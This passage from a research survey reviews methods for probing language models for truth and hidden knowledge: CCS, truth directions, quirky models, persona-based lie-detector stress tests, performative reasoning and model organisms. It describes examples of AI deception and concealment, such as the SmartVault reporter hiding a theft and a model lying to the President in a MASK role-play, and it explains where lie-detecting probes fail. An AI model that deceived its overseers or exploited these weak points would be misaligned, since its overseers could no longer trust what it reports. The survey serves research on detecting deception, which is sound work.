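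These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. CCS might still find truth if it were the most prominent property in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

#### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The researchers first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and recorded the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The accuracy of the CCS probes on the reviews fell to about 50%. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding groups in unlabelled data, also sorted the prompts by the added word.

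In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a random opinion of the review. All three methods predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The activations still contained information about the review. When the researchers plotted them, they saw two large groups for Alice's opinion, each divided into smaller groups for the reviews.

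In a subtler version, the task was to choose the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she opposed capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did fairly well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

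The effects were weaker in an instruction-tuned model. The researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes followed it, and the version with companies had no clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have produced the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

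These experiments use artificial prompts, but they refute the claim that consistency is enough to identify what a model knows. Burns has suggested that only a few features would be as consistent as truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a change to the method for cases in which another feature is more prominent than knowledge. The change would help in the experiments with bananas and sheds, but it would not help researchers decide which of several consistent sets of opinions belongs to the model.

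### Truth directions

The failure on negated statements is simpler to fix with labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on statements together with their negations, and found that these probes also worked on other topics. They also ran patching experiments, which copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, and found the information about truth mainly at the end of the statement.

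One of Marks and Tegmark's methods finds a truth direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true statements. Researchers can then add this direction to the activations for a false statement and check whether the model begins to treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark found that directions calculated this way worked better for such interventions than those from other kinds of probe.

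The results could have been misleading if true and false statements tended to use different words. To check this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone and compared it with the published probes for models of 13 and 70 billion parameters.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
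| Cities, with negations | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

The probes must therefore read something that the model computes from the meaning of the statements, though not necessarily truth.

#### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a possible reason why a network would represent truth when its training rewards only prediction. It studies artificial sequences that each contain two claims, where either both claims are true or both have randomly chosen answers.

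As an invented example, suppose half of the sequences are true and each claim has ten possible answers. If the first claim is correct, the sequence is probably one of the true ones, and the second claim has a 92% chance of being correct. If the first claim is wrong, the second was filled in at random and has a 10% chance. A network that represents whether the first claim is true can therefore predict the second one better. In the experiment, a single-layer network developed a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence in the second answer.

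Real text may work in a similar way, since an article that makes one false claim is more likely to make another. If so, a next-word predictor does have a use for truth, contrary to what sceptics argue. But the direction would be useful for judging how reliable a speaker is, so it might behave differently when the model itself is playing an unreliable speaker.

#### Two directions instead of one

The success of Marks and Tegmark's probes did not explain why probes trained only on affirmative statements (those without "not") had failed. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that the activations separate along two directions. They describe the activations a for a statement as

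a ≈ μ + τt_G + τst_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues choose the two directions that minimize this formula's squared error.

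The table gives an invented example of how this can mislead a probe. The activations move 1 unit along the general direction and 1.5 units along the polarity-sensitive one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might add the two numbers, because both are positive for true affirmative statements and negative for false ones.

| Statement | General | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
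| Rome is in Italy (true) | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Rome is in France (false) | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Rome is not in France (true) | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rome is not in Italy (false) | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The sum classifies the affirmative statements correctly but reverses the negated ones. If the polarity-sensitive numbers were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the sum would classify all four statements correctly. The same training method can therefore succeed or fail on negation, depending on how strong each direction is in the model and layer. The polarity-sensitive number is positive whenever the statement pairs Rome with Italy, whether or not it contains "not", so in this example it tracks whether the city and the country belong together.

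Bürger and colleagues estimated the general direction from five of their six topics and tested it on the sixth. In LLaMA3-8B, it separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 and worked for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German, although the training statements included neither. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 families.

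#### Which models and layers

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that whether a probe works on negated statements may depend less on the probe than on the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) supports this. Its probes, trained on simple affirmative facts, were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, they almost always scored false negated statements as truer than true ones, with an AUC close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative facts also classified the negated ones correctly. The early layers may represent which things belong together before the model has processed the word "not".

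*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar reversal in two pretrained models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. A probe trained on simple statements about cities scored true negated statements lower than false negated ones, by 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and 1.43 in Apertus. The probe's direction encoded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation.

Even with a high AUC, a probe can miss many true statements if it must reject nearly all false ones. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated the general direction in 15 specially trained models and tested it on 200 new statements, with AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the threshold let through only 1% of the false statements, typically only half of the true ones passed. With a limit of 5%, about three quarters did. Someone using such a probe to approve plans for the SmartVault would have to reject many safe plans or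 accept some dangerous ones.

### Models that give one speaker the wrong answers

Researchers applied most of these probes to statements they had written, not to the model's own answers. Mallen and colleagues instead used their "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but not when it names Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model whose prompt names Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 34 = 67. They made 96 quirky models from 12 tasks and eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

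The main probes were trained only on prompts with Alice. The model gives the correct answer in those prompts, so a probe could learn to read either the correct answer or the model's answer, just as the SmartVault's reporter could become a direct translator or a human simulator. The prompts with Bob show which one a probe has learned. Most probes in the middle layers read the correct answer, but some in later layers read the answer the model was about to give.

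The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between a probe that followed Bob's answers and one that followed Alice's. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Following Bob's answers would have given an AUC of 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way to the ceiling, which is encouraging for anyone who can label only easy questions.

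CCS recovered 54% of the difference when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, as its designers had intended. Its performance also depended heavily on how the questions were phrased. On one model, CCS recovered 67% of the difference when every question followed the same template and none when the researchers mixed ten templates, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favour, CCS rarely switched to tracking the model's output. When it failed, it had usually done badly on Alice's questions too, so researchers would have had some warning.

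Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without working out the correct ones, an approach similar to the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic anomaly detection. They measured how the probes' readings at different layers normally varied on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any answer with an unusual combination of readings. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. It used no examples of Bob's errors, but it had trouble with tasks in which the models had not fully learned to make those errors.

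### Different speakers in the same model

A quirky model learns its two ways of answering in training, but a single sentence in the prompt can give an ordinary chat model a new persona. If that persona believes the Earth is flat, a truth probe could track either the persona's belief or the view the model expresses as an ordinary assistant.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 questions for each persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 answers. The researchers checked that the assistant gave the correct answer five times out of five, and call this answer the model's default belief.

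At first, each false answer followed a persona's prompt and each true answer followed the assistant's prompt. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers also placed both answers after the same persona's prompt. They then designed three further tests, each of which sets truth against something that usually goes with it:

- *Likelihood*: the prompt rewards wrong answers, so the false answer is more probable than the true one.
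- *Persona belief*: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

The table shows the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two probes are trained on the kind of statements used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, presented either on their own or as replies in a chat. The third is a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

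| Test | Plain statements | Statements in a chat | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.628 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Same persona's prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Likelihood | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Persona belief | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on plain statements was not much better than chance with the personas, and most of the improvement came from putting the same statements in a chat. Both older probes failed the compliance test badly. An AUC of 0.070 means a wrong answer in the right format nearly always scored higher than a correct answer in the wrong format. Evaluators also reward compliance with instructions, so this failure shows how a probe that seems to detect truth could instead be detecting whether an answer is acceptable.

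To train the new probe, the researchers added questions with prompts that told the model always to answer incorrectly, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were factually correct. They say the probe's perfect scores on the three tests are not very surprising, since this training data already separated truth from compliance and likelihood. The persona results are better evidence because the training data included none of those personas, and the probe's AUC on them was at least 0.900 in all three models.

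Other confounding features probably remain. Probes for lying or deception also often failed when both answers followed the same persona's prompt. One of these probes, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the activations after asking the model whether it has just lied. On Gemma 4 31B, it scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but its AUC with a shared persona's prompt was only 0.171, so it must have been detecting something the three tests did not cover. The personas also came from short prompts and single questions, whereas real models may drift into a persona over a long conversation.

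### When most people would accept the false answer

The labelled probes have become much better at handling new topics, negation and personas since 2023. But the tests that show this mostly use statements on which informed people agree, so they do not settle whether the probes detect truth or predicted acceptance. Von Klinski and colleagues also discard any question that the ordinary assistant gets wrong. This suits their purpose, which is to test whether a probe can recover something the model has shown it knows, but it removes the cases in which a model gives a false answer because evaluators would accept it.

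Farquhar and colleagues tested probes trained without labels on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The probes for Chinchilla did poorly with an ordinary prompt, but did better when the prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should not matter to a method that detects what the model knows. However, Burns and colleagues warn that CCS can work only if the model is actively evaluating whether a statement is true. The instruction may have caused Chinchilla to do this, and without it there may have been no such evaluation for the probes to detect.

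A better test would be to train a probe only on labelled statements whose truth or falsity is settled, then apply it to misconceptions that the model's evaluators share. Even if the probe classified those misconceptions as false, it could be detecting what experts accept, because researchers rely on experts for the correct labels.

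## Decodable information versus information the model uses and expresses

Even if a probe detected truth rather than what experts accept, it would show only that the activations contain enough information to work out what is true. It would not show whether the model uses that information or expresses it, which are two separate claims. In the SmartVault, a probe might read from the activations that the diamond is gone. The system uses this information if it relies on it to predict the video or to decide where to send guards, and expresses it if it reports to the owners that the diamond is gone. A system could use the information without reporting it, which is the case that worries Christiano and colleagues. It could also report the information but fail to use it, for example by sending the guards to the wrong place.

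### When the probe does the work

Even the claim that a probe can read something from a model needs care, because the probe may have worked it out for itself. As an invented example, suppose a model's activations contain two numbers, x and y, which record the colours of two cards (1 for red and 0 for black). A researcher wants to know whether the model represents that the cards match. A linear probe gives each pair a score of

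w₁x + w₂y + b

Two red cards score w₁ + w₂ + b and two black cards score b, for a total of w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The two mismatched pairs score w₁ + b and w₂ + b, which add up to the same total. The matching pairs therefore cannot both score higher than both mismatched pairs, so the linear probe cannot classify every pair correctly. A probe with an extra layer can compare x with y and classify every pair correctly, even if the model never compared the cards.

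A probe can also memorise its training labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes' accuracy at labelling parts of speech with their accuracy on a control task. In the control task, each distinct word had a randomly chosen label that stayed the same in every sentence, so only the probe could have learned the labels, not the language model. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective at labelling parts of speech than probes with extra layers, and about as accurate.

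The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. One probe it tested scored 74% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had suggested the opposite. Activations usually encode which word the model is reading, which is enough for a probe to look up that word's random label.

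Other researchers shuffle the labels between examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with small networks that track whether a running count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.9% of the time, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. This rules out memorisation, but the card probe would pass the same test even though it compares the cards itself. It would score 100% on the real labels and about 50% on the shuffled ones, which have no pattern to learn. A better check for that problem is to train the same kind of probe on the information in the prompt, without the model. If it does just as well, the model may have contributed nothing.

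As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs thousands of examples to become accurate saves few bits, because its early predictions are poor. The measure therefore reflects both how accurately and how easily a probe can extract the information.

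### The claim of hidden knowledge

The claim that models know more than they say usually rests on comparing a probe with the model's own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes work by Orgad and colleagues, who probed the tokens that contain a model's answer and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

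In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a measurement. They scored possible answers to factual questions with an internal method, which used the model's activations, and an external method, which used the token probabilities observable in its output. The internal method did better, with a relative gap of 40%. With a gap of that size, if the external method scored 0.50, for example, the internal method would score 0.70.

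Villuri and colleagues asked how much of such a gap a researcher could close without looking inside the model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right half the time.

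A linear probe on the activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data. A method that only measured word overlap between the conclusion and the premises reached 0.759.

Part of the probe's success came from how plausible each conclusion sounded. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, versus 0.962 with them. But when the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence that swapped who did what, the probe reached only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases the model must have computed something about the argument.

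Most of this information had also reached the model's output. The logit margin between YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without any probe or training. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, below which the answer would change to NO.

Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a new threshold, about 2.93, to the margins for 29 of the logical structures, then counted an answer on the remaining structure as YES only if its margin was above that threshold. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

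#### A correct ranking with a misplaced threshold

Four invented conclusions show how a model can rank every item correctly and still be right only half the time.

| Conclusion | Logit margin | Probability of YES | Answer with threshold at 0 | Answer with threshold at 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 4.1 | 98% | YES | YES |
| B (valid) | 3.4 | 97% | YES | YES |
| C (invalid) | 2.2 | 90% | YES | NO |
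| D (invalid) | 1.5 | 82% | YES | NO |

Both valid conclusions have larger margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1. With the usual threshold of 0, the model outputs YES for all four and gets two right. The median margin is 2.8, halfway between 2.2 and 3.4, and moving the threshold there corrects both errors. If only A had been valid, the same procedure would have wrongly accepted B, because it always accepts half of the items.

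In this example, only the order of the margins is informative, not their level, so the probabilities in the third column would be poor estimates of the model's degree of belief. A reader who took them at face value would conclude that the model was 82% sure of D, although it rated D lower than everything else.

Four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on the real model. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while mostly preserving the order of the margins. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy further, to 90%. The probe had achieved about the same accuracy from the activations without any written reasoning.

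#### Would this work on an evaluator's errors?

Training on a lenient evaluator's verdicts could produce the same pattern. The formula for predicted acceptance can be written as

q = e + b(a − e)

If the evaluator accepts 98% of true claims and 95% of false ones, q lies between 0.95 and 0.98 for every claim. A model that reported q would always say yes. But q would still rise with the model's degree of belief b, so a higher threshold could separate the claims it believed from the rest.

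This stops working when the evaluator is more easily fooled about some claims than others. Suppose one SmartVault plan leads to the faked video from the earlier example, so b = 0.10 but q = 0.953. After another plan, the diamond is probably safe and the evaluator would usually notice a theft, so b = 0.90, a = 0.98 and e = 0.05, which gives q = 0.887. The dangerous plan gets the higher report, so any threshold that accepts the safe plan also accepts the dangerous one.

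The bias in Qwen3-0.6B probably did not come from evaluators. Villuri and colleagues found that the pretrained model already leaned towards YES by 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning. A model's answer can therefore differ from what a probe decodes even when training has not taught the model to withhold anything.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that carry no information about the truth. In *miscalibration*, the logit margin ranks the items well but the threshold is in the wrong place. In *concealment*, a probe can decode the correct answer but the margin cannot rank the items. In *absence*, neither the probe nor the margin does much better than chance.

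| | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

Concealment here means only that the information is in the activations but does not affect the choice between the two answers. It does not imply any intention to deceive. Absence does not prove that the model lacks the information, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

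Qwen3-0.6B's errors on the logic questions were mostly miscalibration. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, so there was also some concealment. This difference almost disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when the model can output only YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
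| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe still added information in larger models, giving the right answer on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

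The threshold also explained why the prompt's wording mattered so much. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, and accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). But moving the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one option order, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, as if the letters' meanings had been swapped.

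#### The maze

An invalid conclusion can sometimes be recognised because it sounds odd, so Villuri and colleagues designed a task in which the answer contains no such clue. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to answer whether a given position is where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path of the same length, so the false positions look exactly like the true ones. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

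Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little hidden knowledge to recover. This result is a useful check on the method, because a probe that found hidden knowledge in every case would be uninformative.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which are 0.087 and 0.204 above chance. Less than half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore appeared in the output, compared with more than four fifths in the logic task. Villuri and colleagues' conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits is well supported for the logic questions but fits this version of the maze much less well.

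#### How far the result extends

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and both tasks used artificial questions with exact labels and one-word answers. In the SmartVault, the owners would not have labels for the difficult cases or know what share of the plans was safe, so they could not set the threshold in the same way. They could try using a threshold fitted to easy cases, but the right threshold changed with the prompt. Thresholds fitted to one phrasing gave accuracies of 63–83% on others.

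When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a baseline that used ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, often predicted correctness better than a probe. For the 4B model, the baseline's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without access to the activations. These results do not contradict Gekhman and colleagues' finding about factual questions, which Villuri and colleagues did not retest. They show that a probe has to outperform both the visible-text baseline and a corrected threshold before its success counts as evidence of concealment.

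### Accurate estimates that do not guide actions

A yes-or-no question tests what a model expresses, but not whether it uses the same information to act. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies this in three games where a player has to infer something hidden. In the first, the model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent who picks each action with a fixed, unknown probability. The second is a simplified form of poker, and the third is The Chameleon, in which one player secretly doesn't know a word the others know.

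The researchers recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model chose an action. They used linear probes to estimate the hidden facts from these activations, and also asked the models about the same facts directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts, including the opponent's strategy and private card. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they could not train an ordinary linear probe and used a cruder method.

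Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the inference themselves by training linear predictors on the actions and payoffs in the prompt. These predictors did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to counting how often the opponent has chosen each action. They were near chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the type of opponent, both of which take more than a linear calculation, so the model had evidently done some of the inference for those facts. The description-length measure supported this conclusion, since the activations at the best layer of Llama 3.1 70B reduced the number of bits needed to transmit the opponent's type by a factor of 1.85.

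Comparing the probes with the models' own statements is less fair, because the probes for the two-action games were trained on about 2,600 games with known answers and the models were not. Some of the gap may therefore be miscalibration of the kind Villuri and colleagues found, which recalibrating the stated answers could remove.

#### What the decoded estimate was worth

Sobotka and colleagues next asked how much better the models could have played. Suppose action A pays 4 points if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B, while action B pays 8 and 3. If the opponent plays A with a probability of 0.7, the average payoffs are

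- for A: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5
- for B: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

A player with this estimate should choose B. The researchers made the same calculation with the probe's estimate in each game, and the resulting choice had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, following the probe achieved 96% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy would have allowed. The model's own play achieved only 34% of the improvement from random to optimal play.

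The models also did worse than they would have by following the estimates they gave when asked. The gap between estimate and action therefore does not depend on the probe, or on whether the model uses the probe's direction. A bias towards the letter A explains part of the gap. When A was the better action according to the probe, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it was much less likely to choose B when B was better. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

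Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models' statements and decisions agree more closely. Results from GPT-5.4 mini are broadly consistent with this, though the agreement may depend on how hard the decision is. In two-action games, following its own stated estimates would have improved the model's expected payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%.

Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimates "internal beliefs", following game theory, where a belief is a probability distribution over the hidden facts. They state that the term does not imply that the model uses the estimates. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, these internal beliefs do well on accuracy but poorly on use.

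### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may settle on an answer long before it expresses one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points. They then tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

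Ordinary linear probes, which read the activations at a single token, performed close to chance. The probes that worked combined the activations from all the tokens so far and learned how much to weight each token. A probe can therefore fail because it reads the wrong activations.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the other language model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and gradually became more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the other model reading the text improved at nearly the same rate on GPQA-Diamond, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to have used its written reasoning to help reach the answer.

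In one of the easier cases, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They found that some reasoning was not performative, even on the factual questions, since moments of doubt and sudden realisation were about twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident. In another case, the probe's prediction changed when the model identified a question as being about Python 3, not Python 2.

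#### Commitment is to an answer, which may be false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this kind of early commitment without a probe. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before giving its verdict. After each token, they calculated

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to continuing with each verdict. They say that the model has committed once δ favours the answer it will eventually give by at least 2 (odds of about 7.4 to 1) and never switches sides before the verdict appears.

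On average, commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task and wording. In a stricter version of the experiment, the lead was shorter but still positive. Commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because δ might still change sides later.

On a task of choosing the larger of two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time, but the answer δ favoured just before the verdict always matched the one the model gave. In eight cases the model committed early to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe δ as a forecast of the model's output, not a detector of truth.

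The same caution applies to the results of Boppana and colleagues, who write about the model's belief but trained their probes to predict its final answer. If a model settled early on whatever answer an evaluator would accept, the probe would become confident just as early.

### What a model is able to put into words

A language model may be unable to use some of the information in its network in any answer, however honest it is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the information the model can use. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

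Most probes learn from labels, but the lens measures how activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). If a pattern tends to make the model say "France" sooner or later, the lens identifies it as a representation of France that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such representations the J-space. They found it in a band of intermediate layers, as *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes.

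The J-space matters for more than speech. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its more complex abilities. Its fluency, grammar and recall of simple facts mostly did not depend on the J-space.

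A model could therefore use some information without being able to report it. If a probe reads a fact from activations outside the J-space, the model may not be concealing that fact when it fails to mention it, and we couldn't expect a training method such as OpenAI's confessions to make the model report it. Information in the J-space isn't necessarily a belief either, since the model may be ready to say "the diamond is safe" only because it expects the owners to think so.

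### What changing the activations can and cannot show

Researchers can test whether a model uses information by editing its activations, as they did in the Othello experiments. Similar edits have had weaker effects on larger models.

Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a particular estimate of its opponent. They then compared its choices with those it made when the opponent actually matched that estimate. In the two-action games, the edit moved the choices in the right direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B at poker, the result was close to chance. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ slightly by editing activations, but this rarely changed which answer δ favoured and did not reliably change the verdict.

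These results show that the edited states have some influence. A weak effect may mean that the model makes little use of the information, or that the probe's direction is only one part of the representation that guides its choices. Sobotka and colleagues regard the second possibility as one way a model can fail to use an accurate estimate, and leave open where in the network the failure occurs.

*Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information in it. Suppose a model stores its verdict on a claim in two directions, and each adds 2 to the logit margin if the claim is true and subtracts 2 if it is false. The margin is 4 or −4. Deleting one direction changes it to 2 or −2, so every answer stays the same and the deleted direction looks irrelevant. A new probe trained on the edited activations would detect the remaining copy.

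Large edits can mislead in the other direction, because a strong enough vector may change the answer by putting the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. The change is then weak evidence of how the model normally reaches its answers. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying activations from a real run of the model, as Marks and Tegmark did, instead of adding an artificial vector.

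Even when a natural edit has a large effect, researchers can't tell from that effect whether the edited state represents a belief or a prediction of what evaluators will accept, because either can control an answer. To tell them apart, researchers need a model that they know holds one view and expresses another.

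## Testing the methods on models whose beliefs are known

Researchers try to build models whose beliefs are known by training each one to have a specific property, such as concealing a particular fact. They call these models "model organisms," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They can score a lie detector by how well it separates a model organism's lies from its honest answers.

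The score means little unless the organism believes the opposite of what it says, and showing that it does requires detecting the lie by some other method. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use only organisms whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. This leaves out any lie that no current method can expose, such as a denial of tampering that fooled everyone at the SmartVault.

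### Habits, roles and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some result. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may want its owner to think it does, or it may whine because whining has got it into the garden before. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is more likely to be repeating a habit.

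A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice has probably also learned a habit, so if a lie detector fails on it, there may have been no lie to detect. The same doubt applies to Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, although their probes only had to find the correct answer, not a lie.

Many tests instead put an ordinary model in a story that gives it a reason to lie. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze, as if it were writing fiction. It may have been playing a character, as an actor does, rather than lying.

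Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. These questions may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the answers don't show what the models assumed while role-playing.

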